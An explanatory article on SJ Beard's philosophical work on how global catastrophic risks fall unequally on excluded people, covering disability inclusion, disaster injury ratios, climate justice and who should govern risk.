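# SJ Beard on justice, inequality and the unequal impacts of global catastrophic risk

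## Who SJ Beard is and what the dispute is about

SJ Beard, a British philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, argues that global catastrophes do the most harm to people whom society already excludes. Beard concludes that this inequality should change how researchers study such catastrophes and how governments and other institutions guard against them.

The argument is part of a dispute within Existential Risk Studies, the academic study of how nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, artificial intelligence (AI) and other dangers could devastate or end humanity, and how to reduce that risk. Much of the field's early work treated the survival of the species as so important that the distribution of harm hardly mattered. Critics of that view, including Beard, make two independent claims. The first is causal, that unequal societies are more prone to catastrophe. The second is moral,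 that planners should give particular attention to the people whom a catastrophe would hurt most.

### Career

Beard has a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics. Their thesis was on the work of the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit and on population ethics, the study of how to compare possible future populations that differ in size and in how well their members live. Beard named Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) as their favourite book in *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. In the book, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He argues that the step from 99% to 100% is a greater loss than the step from peace to 99%, because survivors of the 99% war might rebuild civilisation, while extinction rules out every later generation.

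Beard joined the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005, for a postdoctoral post in population ethics. Beard then moved to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and worked there for a decade, according to Cherry (2025), whose *Book review* in the *Church Times* discusses Beard's latest book. In an interview with CSER, *SJ Beard, Academic Programme Manager and Senior Research Associate*, Beard described focusing less over that time on particular problems and more on the "quite broad classes of vulnerability and exposure to risk" that humanity creates through the way it organises its societies.

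According to *SJ Beard*, a Foresight Institute profile in Beard's own words, Beard is a research affiliate at Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity and a senior fellow of Microsoft's AI Economy Institute. They also teach AI strategy with BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, and sit on the editorial board of the journal *Futures*.

### Global catastrophic risk and existential risk

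Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in the introduction to *The Era of Global Risk*, define a global catastrophic risk as the risk of an event with at least one of the following features:

- a sudden and widespread disaster that governments and the private sector could not control even by acting together;
- significant harm on a global scale, such as a large and sudden fall in the world's population;
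- the failure of critical global systems, including the cluster of social and technological systems that people call civilisation.

Existential risks are those with the worst possible outcomes, usually understood as human extinction or "the permanent and drastic destruction of [humanity's] potential for desirable future development". The editors have reservations about the wording on potential because it depends on assumptions about which futures are desirable, and they suggest that it might be best to treat extinction risk and existential risk as separate ideas. This matters for justice because judging whether humanity has lost its potential, unlike judging whether it has died out, requires someone to decide, based on their values, what that potential was.

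### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers divide a risk into three parts. The hazard is the harmful event, exposure is who or what lies in its path, and vulnerability is how badly it hurts them.

The tsunami that struck north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011 is an example. The disaster killed nearly 19,000 people and destroyed about 200,000 homes. On the same stretch of coast, some households that lost their houses had owned them outright and had earthquake insurance, while others still owed money on their mortgages and had no such insurance. The hazard and the exposure were the same, but the indebted households had to repay loans on houses that no longer existed and needed new loans to rebuild. Many banks turned such applicants away. In Japan this is known as the double-loan problem, and it is the subject of *Double Debt Disaster*, a short book by Weitzdörfer and Beard (2021).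 Julius Weitzdörfer, the first author, is a scholar of disaster law.

The book attributes much of this vulnerability to institutions. Earthquake insurance was optional, lenders did not require it, and homeowners could buy it only with fire insurance. It did not cover the full cost of the damage. Premiums hardly varied within a prefecture, so they gave buyers little warning about dangerous sites. After the disaster, renters received only a quarter as much as homeowners in relief from charitable funds and housing grants.

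One objection to a bailout is that the uninsured chose to take the risk. The state subsidised the insurance and anyone could buy it. A bailout would be unfair to those who had paid premiums for decades and would discourage others from paying them in future. Weitzdörfer and Beard accept much of this, but reply that farmers and fishermen could not easily move elsewhere, and that lenders who failed to insist on insurance were at least as much to blame as the borrowers. Their main answer is that governments have a duty to prevent the predictable knock-on effects of a disaster, such as bankruptcy and homelessness, whoever is at fault. They therefore think relief should depend on what people need to recover, not on how deserving they are. This will often mean giving more to those who were worst off to begin with, even though they had less to lose.

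This is the closest Beard has come to a book on justice and disaster, and it concerns a single disaster in one of the world's wealthiest countries. At the end, Beard and co-authors extend the lesson to pandemics, super-volcanic eruptions and extreme climate change. They observe, for instance, that British support during the COVID-19 pandemic matched people's previous incomes and tended to leave out those with variable earnings or new businesses. The extension is plausible for pandemics but weaker for a catastrophe in which governments and banks stop working, because the book's remedies are laws, subsidies and insurance schemes that need both.

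In his preface to *The Era of Global Risk*, the cosmologist Martin Rees similarly writes that COVID-19 and climate change both worsen inequality within and between nations. People in the crowded megacities of poorer countries could not isolate from the virus, had minimal medical care and were less likely to get vaccines. The poorest people in the poorest countries will also suffer most from the effects of warming on food and water.

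### Three waves of Existential Risk Studies

Researchers in the field have not always given vulnerability this much attention. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history up to 2020, Beard and Torres (2024) sort the field's work into three "waves", each with its own definitions, values and methods. Beard's co-author, Emile P. Torres, is also a scholar of existential risk.

The techno-utopian wave began with a 2002 paper by Bostrom. It drew on total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that adds most to the sum of well-being, and on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. On these views, if the future could hold vast numbers of flourishing "posthumans", preventing that future would be the worst thing that could happen. Bostrom therefore defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent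 life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He called past wars, epidemics and other calamities "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they had not much changed the total of human happiness and suffering or determined the long-term fate of the species. The history's title alludes to this phrase.

The longtermist wave grew after 2009 out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good and then do it. They began with global poverty, especially tropical diseases such as malaria. Many later decided that most of the people they could help have not been born yet, and adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Their main tool was expected value, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord used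 it to redefine an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value. The movement also brought money and recruits into the field, and Beard and Torres list Beard's Cambridge centre among the institutions it helped found.

The systems-based wave came from contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Earlier researchers usually started with a single cause, such as an asteroid or a hostile AI, and traced its effects. Systems-based researchers study how a shock spreads through connected systems, and why those systems fail. In 2018, Shahar Avin and colleagues at the Cambridge centre, including Weitzdörfer and Rees, proposed a framework for analysing a threat by which critical system it could break, how the damage could spread around the world, and why people might fail to prevent or contain it.

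Three scholars at the University of Copenhagen, Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, brought vulnerability and exposure into the same discussion. In a super-volcanic eruption, they describe the eruption as the hazard, the worldwide failure of agriculture as the vulnerability, and the loss of sunlight as the exposure that links the two. They point out that quite small shocks have destabilised vulnerable societies in the past. An existential catastrophe can therefore start with a smaller hazard.

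Beard and Torres caution against reading the waves as schools. Many scholars have moved between them without noticing much change in their own views, and later waves did not replace earlier ones. Bostrom himself later wrote about "civilizational vulnerabilities", although Beard and Torres think he still put the hazard first. They judged that longtermist effective altruists made up a large part of the field at the time of writing, and perhaps a majority. They acknowledge that they belong to the systems-based wave and are therefore writing the history as participants, though they credit both approaches with valuable insights.

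### Why inequality matters more to the systems-based wave

Longtermist calculations can leave out how harm is distributed. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that some 500 trillion people could live if humanity lasts another ten million years on Earth. On that figure, cutting the chance of imminent extinction by one in a million is worth 500 million lives in expectation. A disaster that killed ten million people without changing the long-term future would count for far less, and it would count the same whether the dead were rich or poor.

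Longtermists can hold this view and still care about the poor. Inequality would enter the calculation if it made extinction more likely or hampered recovery after a collapse. Some longtermists also favour broad measures, such as better education and political systems, to improve the long-run future. In each case, though, inequality counts because of its effect on the total.

Researchers who study systems consider inequality earlier, when estimating risk. If risk depends on vulnerability as well as hazard, an estimate that leaves out who is poor, indebted or cut off from help is less accurate, whatever one thinks about justice. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher whom Beard and Torres treat as a starting point for the wave's ethics, argues on moral grounds that an existential catastrophe would be bad because of the harm to "living, breathing human beings", not because of the value the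 future would lose. This view weakens the sharp distinction between extinction and lesser catastrophes, and with it the reason for setting aside disasters that mostly kill the poor.

Even so, a systems-based approach does not automatically lead to a concern for justice. Beard and Torres describe the systems-based wave as comparatively less interested in ethics, and a researcher could map the world's vulnerabilities without believing that anyone has a duty to remove the unfair ones. Kuhlemann's argument does not require a concern for justice either, since someone could care only about living people and still count all their deaths alike. Beard and Torres add that concern at the end of their history, where they urge the field to become a champion for "a fairer and more equitable global order".

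### The main texts

Beard has written no single treatise on justice and catastrophic risk. Their position has to be pieced together from several works, most of them joint:

- *Double Debt Disaster* (2021), which Beard co-wrote with Weitzdörfer. Part of it had appeared as a chapter, *Law and Policy Responses to Disaster-Induced Financial Distress* (2019).
- *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), which Beard edited with Rees, Catherine Richards and Clarissa Rios Rojas. Beard co-wrote the introduction, a chapter on the history of the field with Rachel Bronson and a chapter on inclusion with Sheri Wells-Jensen. Only the afterword is Beard's alone. The chapter on global justice is by Natalie Jones.
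- A statement in support of pluralism in the field (2023), which Beard signed with others.
- *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), which Beard edited with Tom Hobson. It includes the history by Beard and Torres, which first circulated in 2020.
- A set of principles (2024), also a joint text.
- *Existential Hope* (2025), which Beard wrote alone, on how people can face these threats together.

How much each text shows about Beard's own views depends on Beard's role in it. A co-written chapter commits both writers to its claims. By signing a statement, Beard endorsed its wording but not every reason other signatories had for supporting it. Editing is weaker evidence still, since Beard chose to publish Jones's argument about global justice but did not make it.

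## Who is harmed by catastrophe and who is kept from helping

Beard's fullest discussion of who suffers in a catastrophe, and who could help to prevent one, is a chapter written with Sheri Wells-Jensen, a linguist at Bowling Green State University who also works on disability and space travel. Wells-Jensen is blind, and Beard is neurodivergent and legally blind, with some usable vision. The chapter, *We Have to Include Everyone* (Wells-Jensen and Beard, 2023), argues that humanity should not leave the prevention of catastrophes to the people it considers most able, because doing so wastes what disabled people and other marginalised groups could contribute and so endangers everyone.

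### The burning room

The chapter begins with a high-school drama class that Wells-Jensen visited. After three minutes of preparation, each team of students improvised a scene in which a fire breaks out while they are in a living room with a blind companion. Most teams escaped or put the fire out, and a few let the house burn down. In every scene someone rescued the blind character, who never rescued anyone.

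Wells-Jensen and Beard think the students had it backwards. In a real house fire, the lights may fail, and thick smoke makes sight one of the least reliable senses. A blind person, who moves about without sight every day, would be well placed to lead the others out. The example is hypothetical, and much would depend on whether that person knew the building, but it shows that circumstances can affect who needs rescuing.

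The authors support planning for people's needs with ramps on evacuation vehicles, sign-language interpreters at briefings and backup power for medical equipment, and they think such measures have saved at least hundreds of thousands of lives. But they object to the assumption that someone who needs help cannot also give it. They argue that this assumption also limits disabled people's access to education and work, and so keeps them out of the institutions that prepare for disasters.

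They also find it in fiction. In John Wyndham's novel *The Day of the Triffids* (1951), most of humanity suddenly goes blind and falls prey to venomous walking plants. People had lived alongside the plants for years, so the catastrophe comes from the new vulnerability, not the hazard. Characters who were already blind, and knew how to live without sight, get only a passing mention, as useful for domestic service and breeding.

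### The medical and social models of disability

On the medical model, a disability is a deficiency in a person's body or mind, and the remedy is a cure. On the social model, people differ in what they can do, and society turns some of these differences into disabilities by assuming that everyone can do certain things. Wells-Jensen and Beard give the example of a wheelchair user who arrives at a building with steps at its entrance. On the medical model the problem is her body, while on the social model it is the steps, since a ramp would let everyone in.

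They apply the same reasoning to danger. *Vulnerabilisation*, a term they take from the philosophers Shelley Tremain and Havi Carel, is the process by which institutions and social settings make a person vulnerable. The indebted Japanese homeowners in Beard's earlier book with Weitzdörfer would be an example. If institutions create vulnerability, they can also reduce it, and a person's helplessness in one setting is weak evidence of what that person could do in another.

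Some of the best evidence for this comes from the *2023 Global Survey on Persons with Disabilities and Disasters*, for which the United Nations' disaster agency (UNDRR) collected 6,342 responses from 132 countries. UN DESA's *Building resilience and reducing exposure and impact from climate-related hazards* (2025) cites the survey's finding that 39% of disabled people would be unable to evacuate without assistance, or would have great difficulty, in a sudden disaster. With early warning and enough time, the figure falls to 23%. Their impairments are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the warning. Some of the remaining difficulty is also social. Of those who need help to evacuate, 28% have nobody to provide it, up from 13% in 2013, and only 11% of disabled people say local information about disasters comes in formats they can use.

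However, the social model explains only part of the harm. *Crisis affected people with intellectual disabilities* (Rohwerder, 2026) reviews 40 papers on wars, disasters and epidemics. Many of the causes of harm in the review are social, such as poverty, stigma and untrained responders, but others come partly from the impairment itself. Some people with intellectual disabilities find it hard to recognise danger, remember instructions or make quick decisions, and some may be biologically more vulnerable to COVID-19. Training helps some people more than others. After an earthquake programme in Japanese special schools, most children with mild intellectual disabilities could protect themselves without a teacher's instruction. Those with more severe disabilities still could not, although they no longer panicked at the alarm.

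Death rates are also hard to interpret. UN DESA estimates that disabled people die in extreme climate events at twice the rate of others, but the estimate dates from 2018 and recent data are scarce. UN DESA also attributes about half of all COVID-19 deaths to disabled people. *Mortality trends in people with disabilities before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the COVID-19 death rate among disabled people in South Korea was 4.8 times that of the general population in 2020 and 6.5 times in 2022. Age explains part of the difference, because disabled people are older on average and the virus was most dangerous to older people. These figures show that disabled people were at greater risk, but not how much of that risk came from exclusion.

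The evidence that institutions keep disabled people out of disaster planning is more direct. In UNDRR's survey, 86% of respondents had played no part in planning for disasters in their communities, while 57% said they were willing to. UN DESA found the same low level of participation in 2013. In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used to offer a course that trained state and local agencies to include disabled people in disaster response. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in a November 2026 post, *After Disaster Strikes, Are People with Disabilities Getting the Help They Need?*, that FEMA withdrew the course in 2025 to comply with new executive orders. In two of the three states GAO examined, local partners had not coordinated with FEMA's regional disability specialist before a disaster.

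### How many people a catastrophe would injure

Wells-Jensen and Beard argue that a global catastrophe would make the inclusion of disabled people far more important, because it would disable so many of its survivors. They use two rules of thumb: natural disasters injure about three people for each one they kill, and wars injure about nine. If a catastrophe killed 10% of the world's 8 billion people, 800 million would die and 7.2 billion would survive. Three injuries per death would leave a third of the survivors injured (2.4 billion people), and nine would leave all of them injured. A society that treated injured people as unable to work would then struggle to rebuild.

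The authors say that these ratios are highly variable, and the sources they cite support this. Murray, King and colleagues (2002), in *Armed conflict as a public health problem*, discuss a 9:1 ratio, but it compares indirect deaths from war, such as those from disease, with direct ones. They traced the ratio to its original source and found no reported data behind it. For people injured per person killed, they give a range of 1.9 to 13.0. Nine falls within that range, but they did not establish it as a typical value.

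Recent wars suggest lower ratios. *Injuries, Death, and Disability Associated with 11 Years of Conflict in Baghdad*, a survey of 900 households, found that 39.1% of intentional injuries were fatal, or about 1.6 injured survivors per death. *Prevalence, causes and outcomes of war-related civilian injuries*, a survey in northern Ethiopia, recorded 105 deaths and 135 physical disabilities among injured civilians, or about 1.3 disabled survivors per death.

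The rule of three is roughly right as a worldwide average for earthquakes. *The Human Impact of Earthquakes* gives about 373,000 deaths and nearly a million known injuries between 1980 and 2009. But Wyss and Trendafiloski (2009), in *The ratio of injured to fatalities in earthquakes*, reject a constant ratio, having found a median of 50 injuries per death in industrialised countries and 2.5 in developing ones. They attributed most of the gap to the quality of buildings. When a shallow earthquake struck directly beneath poorly constructed buildings in Bam, Iran, in 2003, it injured only one person for every three it killed. A low ratio of injuries to deaths can therefore indicate greater vulnerability, because people who would have survived in a stronger building died instead.

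Applied to a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, these ratios give very different results:

| Injured per death | Where the ratio comes from | Number injured | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Bam earthquake | 0.3 billion | 4% |
| 1.3 | Ethiopian survey (disabled survivors only) | 1.0 billion | 14% |
| 1.6 | Baghdad survey | 1.3 billion | 18% |
| 2.5 | Earthquakes in developing countries | 2.0 billion | 28% |
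| 3 | Rule of thumb for natural disasters | 2.4 billion | 33% |
| 9 | Rule of thumb for wars | 7.2 billion | 100% |
| 50 | Earthquakes in industrialised countries | 40 billion | Impossible |

The last row shows why ratios from ordinary disasters cannot simply be scaled up. If a share *d* of the population dies and *r* people are injured per death, the injured make up *rd*/(1 − *d*) of the survivors. That share cannot exceed 100%, so *r* can be at most (1 − *d*)/*d*. The limit is 9 when 10% of people die, 3 when 25% die and 1 when half die. Wells-Jensen and Beard's upper figure is therefore the largest possible. The cause of death also matters, since a famine or pandemic would cause different injuries from an earthquake, and perhaps a different number of them.

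Their conclusion holds even with much lower numbers. At the Ethiopian ratio, about a billion people would be newly disabled, in addition to survivors who were already disabled. Ordinary disasters have the same effect on a smaller scale. Inside Climate News points out in an article on the Los Angeles wildfires that each disaster can disable some of its survivors, so more people are vulnerable when the next one strikes.

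### What disabled people could contribute

Wells-Jensen and Beard estimate that 20% of people are disabled, or about 1.6 billion. UNDRR's figure is 16%, or about 1.3 billion. If the ability to work on global risks is spread evenly through the population, excluding all disabled people would lose about a sixth to a fifth of those who could help. This would be true even if disabled people had no special talent for the work, but Wells-Jensen and Beard also suggest that disability can bring particular strengths, and they give three examples from areas in which they have worked.

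Their first example is foresight, the systematic study of what may happen in the future. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, tend to be open-minded, believe they can improve, and accept the role of chance in life. Wells-Jensen and Beard would expect to find these traits in people used to living in a world not designed for them. This is a conjecture, and they acknowledge that, as far as they know, neither the inventors of superforecasting nor its critics have considered whether disabled people are more likely to have these traits.

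They also argue that disabled people would improve forecasting by making groups more diverse, even if they were individually no better at forecasting. Variety can help because, when a group averages its forecasts, the squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose the true figure is 10 and two people predict 6 and 12. Their squared errors are 16 and 4, which average 10, and the variance of their forecasts is 9. Their average forecast is 9, so its squared error is 1, which equals 10 minus 9.

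However, the gain comes from differences between the forecasts rather than between the forecasters, so adding disabled forecasters would help only if they tended to make different errors from everyone else and were not much less accurate. Wells-Jensen and Beard say that foresight researchers usually assess diversity by characteristics such as field, affiliation, cultural background and values. They cite no test of whether groups that include disabled people forecast better.

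Beard reports that being neurodivergent has helped them be creative and productive, despite many challenges, and that others have told them the same. The chapter mentions an informal survey that found unusually high rates of autism, ADHD, depression and anxiety among readers of *Slate Star Codex*, a blog popular with people who study existential risk. Because the survey covered the blog's readers rather than the researchers themselves, it suggests at most that neurodivergent people are common in circles close to the field, and it does not show that they make its research better.

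The second example is space settlement, which some researchers favour as insurance against disasters on Earth, although others think it could create new dangers. Low gravity, extreme light and cramped quarters force every astronaut to adapt, and Wells-Jensen and Beard suggest that disabled people may find this easier because they already have practice. A blind astronaut would be no worse off if the lights failed. They also discuss universal design, which means designing things so that as many people as possible can use them. Controls that blind people can identify by touch would also help sighted people to work faster, and in the dark, much as the raised dots on the F and J keys help touch-typists. They concede that researchers have studied universal design surprisingly little.

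Their third example, bioethics, concerns values more than performance. Wells-Jensen and Beard say that researchers on existential risk often assume, without much argument, the transhumanist view that people should overcome the limits of human biology. Disabled people have reason to be wary of this view because their differences are likely to be the first an enhancement programme would try to eliminate. Many do not want a cure and would prefer respect and accommodation. Drawing on the philosopher Melinda Hall, Wells-Jensen and Beard propose a "social model of enhancement", in which society enhances people by giving them more opportunities to use their abilities. One can accept this as a reason to include disabled people in the debate without agreeing that biological enhancement is a mistake. Wells-Jensen and Beard also call it a near universal law that diversity promotes creativity and resilience,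 a much stronger claim than their evidence supports.

Wells-Jensen and Beard extend the argument to other excluded groups, including women, migrants, poor people, people of colour and people in the Global South. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, warned in 1951 that machines might one day surpass human thinking. The authorities soon pursued him because he was gay, and he died in 1954. Wells-Jensen and Beard treat his case as an example of what humanity has lost through prejudice. He might plausibly have continued his work on the dangers of AI, but nobody can know what it would have achieved.

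Latwin (2026), in *Learning From the Disabled*, makes much the same case for treating disabled people as experts in emergency planning. Nguyen-Trung, Trinh and colleagues (2025) put the idea into practice in their research for *Vulnerabilities of people with different types of disabilities in disasters*, working with a disabled people's organisation in Hanoi. Four of the five fieldworkers were disabled, as were four of the five members of the organisation's team who analysed the interviews. The project shows that disabled people can lead research on risk, but it had no comparison team, so it is unclear whether their participation changed the findings.

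### Unequal exposure to AI

The science-fiction writer William Gibson is usually credited with saying that the future is already here but unevenly distributed. People normally say this about new technologies, but Wells-Jensen and Beard apply it to risks. Some communities in the Arctic, in the tropics and on small islands already live with climate dangers that others will face later, and have begun to adapt. They may therefore know more about adaptation than experts at elite universities in temperate countries.

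For AI, the chapter's examples are prisoners and people in wars where armed forces have used lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The authors suggest, without citing research, that these people may understand the harms of AI better than technical experts do. People who live with a technology can report effects that its designers may not know about. Their experience is less useful for judging dangers that nobody has faced yet, such as the loss of human control over a far more capable system.

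Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, make a related argument about rich and poor countries. They describe three ways in which AI developed mainly in the Global North endangers people in the South:

- Armed forces have used partly or fully autonomous weapons in the Middle East and Africa, including in Libya.
- Chatbots threaten jobs in countries such as the Philippines, where many people work in call centres for foreign companies and the state provides less of a safety net.
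- AI increases the demand for minerals from the South and adds to the electronic waste that ends up there.

Singh and Vale give these examples to show unequal exposure and vulnerability. Their evidence dates from 2021 or earlier and is uneven. One of the main reports they cite on civilian casualties is about drones, many of which are controlled by human operators. Their claim about jobs was largely a forecast. They do not compare the total harm from AI in the North and the South, so the essay makes unequal exposure plausible but does not measure it.

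Wells-Jensen and Beard want researchers to learn from people who already face the risks. Singh and Vale go further and argue that present and near-future harms to the South deserve more concern than speculation about superintelligence. They call these harms existential, using the word for threats to the survival of particular populations as well as the usual threats to humanity as a whole. One can accept that the harms are grave and unjust without calling them existential.

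### Whether extinction would be equal for all

Wells-Jensen and Beard hope that inclusion will help to prevent human extinction, among other outcomes. But they do not discuss a possible objection, that inequality has no bearing on extinction because everyone would die, rich or poor, disabled or not.

Singh and Vale come closest to an answer, arguing that "one-hit knock-outs", such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear apocalypse, are only a subset of existential risks. Following Liu and colleagues at Copenhagen, they add that smaller events and slow social changes can combine into an existential threat, and that societies differ in how exposed and vulnerable they are. On this view, the harms leading up to extinction could be very unequal, even if everyone died in the end. Poorer societies might collapse first, and their collapse might help bring down the rest. Many catastrophes would also stop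 short of extinction. In the 10% catastrophe example, 7.2 billion people would still be alive, and their prospects would depend on where they lived and who was willing to help them.

This answer is weaker for a sudden catastrophe. If a hostile AI killed everyone within a few days, there would be little time for some people to suffer more than others. But the objection concerns only who is harmed. Wells-Jensen and Beard also argue that exclusion makes catastrophes harder to prevent, which could be true even of one that killed everyone at once. They call it "undeniable" that many effects of excluding disabled people bear directly on existential risk, but they do not estimate how much greater inclusion would reduce the risk.

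## Whether justice should change which risks come first and who governs them

Wells-Jensen and Beard's argument about exclusion concerns who takes part in preventing catastrophes. A broader question is whether justice should also affect which risks get priority and who makes the decisions. Three separate claims could support a yes:

- Injustice causes catastrophic risk.
- Fair policies reduce risk better than unfair ones.
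- Justice matters even when it does not reduce risk.

Evidence from history and politics could refute the claims about causes and policies, but not the moral claim that justice matters in itself.

### Injustice as a cause of risk

Much research on catastrophic risk concerns accidents and malice, such as a virus leaking from a laboratory or a terrorist group releasing an engineered one. In *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, a chapter of the book Beard co-edited, Jones (2023) accepts that these dangers are real but argues that they are only part of the problem. Political and economic systems shape what individuals want and can do, and Jones thinks researchers will misunderstand the risks if they ignore how unjust those systems are.

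Jones's main example is climate change. Between 1751 and 2017, the United States produced about 25% of all carbon dioxide emissions, and the European Union and the United Kingdom another 22%. India, Africa and South America produced around 3% each. The countries most exposed and vulnerable to the effects of climate change are mostly poorer ones that contributed little to it. Jones traces this pattern to colonialism and to later economic arrangements that kept moving wealth from the Global South to the North. Jones thinks writers such as Ord and Kuhlemann obscure the pattern when they describe climate change as the sum of everyone's small choices.

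These figures show unequal responsibility and unequal harm. They are weaker evidence that inequality caused the warming, since the same total emissions would have heated the planet just as much if everyone had emitted an equal share. Supporting the causal claim would require showing how unequal power increases emissions or blocks efforts to cut them.

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Beard's former Cambridge centre, supplies one in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023), another chapter of the same book. He calls the crisis a "tragedy of the elite, not the public". From 1990 to 2015, the richest 1% of people produced 15% of emissions, more than twice the share of the poorest half. For decades the fossil-fuel industry also lobbied against climate policy, set up fake community groups and paid for work that cast doubt on climate science. Kemp thinks every catastrophic hazard that humans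 create follows this pattern, in which a small group profits while everyone bears the risk. He calls the powerful producers of these hazards "Agents of Doom".

If Kemp is right, ranking hazards one by one is a poor way to set priorities. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks this century. Kemp considers the climate figure largely baseless. He also argues that no single hazard is an existential risk, because the outcome depends on how vulnerable societies are and how they respond. He would rather tackle causes that several risks share, including the political power of the people who produce those risks.

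Kemp's historical evidence includes Caracol, a Mayan city-state that went through two similar droughts. It came through one with few signs of breakdown. The other coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis, at a time when warfare and inequality divided the city. The comparison is suggestive, but it involves only one city and cannot separate the effect of inequality from that of war.

Evidence that more equal societies collapse just as often, or build dangerous technologies just as readily, would count against the claim. Injustice does not cause asteroid strikes, although it may affect who survives them. Jones says research on the link with justice is particularly needed for nuclear weapons, biological risks, volcanoes and AI. For now, the causal claim is best supported for climate change, and even there the evidence is stronger on why governments acted slowly than on why emissions rose.

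### Fairness as a way to reduce risk

Jones bases the argument for fair policies mainly on climate diplomacy. In the United Nations climate convention of 1992, countries agreed that developed nations should take the lead. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrialised countries only. The Paris Agreement of 2015 required a pledge from every country, and some countries made part of their pledge conditional on help from richer ones. Throughout, according to Jones, many rich governments treated equity as an obstacle to action. Poorer countries would not accept cuts that threatened their development, and thirty years of disagreement followed. Governments have not yet negotiated at length over newer risks, so they could deal with fairness from the start.

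Jones also describes economic rules that hold back climate action in poor countries. Foreign investors can bring legal claims against governments that tax carbon or refuse drilling permits, and poor countries have the least money to fight these claims. By 2018, debt repayments took more than 10% of developing countries' revenues on average. Patents have reduced imports of solar technology. Debt relief or a patent waiver could therefore make the world fairer and cut emissions.

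The same history also contains evidence on the other side. Kyoto divided rich and poor countries most sharply, and it ran into trouble partly because the economies and emissions of China, Brazil and others grew so quickly that the division was soon out of date. A rule that most countries once considered fair can later cause deadlock. Some climate measures have also hurt the poor, as when dams displaced whole communities or demand for ethanol pushed up food prices. Jones presents these as failures of justice, though such dams can still cut emissions.

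Kemp argues that most emission cuts are worthwhile for the country that makes them, because they bring cleaner air, better health and energy security, and that these benefits appear to be largest in less developed countries. On this view, countries do not have to share out a sacrifice, and the concern with fair shares rests partly on a mistake about costs and does not help the poorest. Jones and Kemp both expect a safer climate and a fairer world to go together, but they would give negotiators different advice.

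Ord warns more generally that it would be "a disaster" to frame the protection of humanity's future as one side's cause in a political divide (quoted in McLaughlin 2024, *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*). Talk of blame and redistribution would make risk harder to reduce if it drove away governments or companies whose cooperation was essential. Jones could reply that avoiding the subject did not produce agreement on climate change either.

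### Who should decide

In March 2024, Beard and 26 others signed CSER's *Catastrophic and Existential Risk Studies* (2024), a short set of principles for the field. Its three commitments on justice are that the people most likely to be harmed by new threats, or already harmed by misguided responses to old ones, have "special expertise", that everyone must have a say in how society responds, and that fighting injustice now "makes all of us more resilient".

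The signatories support this with examples of experts who were wrong. Eminent academics predicted famines that would kill hundreds of millions of people, and others warned that humanity was degenerating. The campaigns that followed greatly harmed people the authorities considered unfit to make their own decisions about having children. A wider group of decision-makers might have noticed the errors, or at least objected to the campaigns.

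Ord and Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor who co-founded the Cambridge centre, also signed. Ord's signature shows that someone who gives priority to existential risk can also support broad participation. Agreement may have been easier because the principles leave hard questions open, such as how much money should go to addressing present injustice and what should happen when the public and the experts disagree. The principles treat scientific methods and peer review as essential for identifying and measuring threats, but give everyone a say in the response.

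Beard takes up similar themes in *Existential Hope* (2025). According to Cherry's review, Beard concludes that the forces threatening humanity as a whole are already oppressing and dehumanising the most vulnerable people. Cherry adds that Beard criticises heroic action and striving for utopia, and ends the book with Archbishop Desmond Tutu's account of *ubuntu*, which emphasises belonging and community. Cherry's summary does not include Beard's argument for the link between dehumanisation and global risk.

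Beard also discussed the book in February 2026 on a Foresight Institute podcast, *How your personal moral compass helps you build a better world*. According to the hosts' summary, the discussion covers the dangers of aiming for a "happy ever after" state of the world and the idea that improving things one generation at a time may be less likely to backfire. It also covers why decisions about AI need input from a broad mix of people and their experiences, as well as from experts, and the idea that an AI with compassion and curiosity about human values may be safer than one with a rigid list of rules.

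Such an AI would have a lot of discretion, so it matters who shapes its character. William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading longtermist, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a handful of AI companies currently decide what that character is, and that only a few people are responsible for it even in the leading companies.

A serious challenge to broad participation comes from Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*. They start from the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political liberty, including one vote each. Porter and Gibbons reply that such people would also want every earlier generation to have followed principles that kept humanity alive, and that democracy may not always be the system that does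 this best. They describe three weaknesses:

- **Ignorance.** One vote almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study politics.
- **Irrationality.** Voters gain little from reasoning carefully, and their own side may punish them for moderating their views.
- **Short-termism.** Politicians who want to be re-elected favour quick, visible benefits and leave the costs to later generations.

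These weaknesses matter more for existential risks, which are often remote, individually unlikely and technically complex. Porter and Gibbons therefore recommend "political experimentalism", which would permit trials of some non-democratic systems.

They do not claim to know of a better system or weigh all the other reasons for democracy, such as its importance for self-respect. They accept that today's democracies arguably outperform today's non-democracies, but doubt that democratic institutions are the reason. An experiment with unequal political rights could also be hard to end, because the people who gained power might refuse to give it back.

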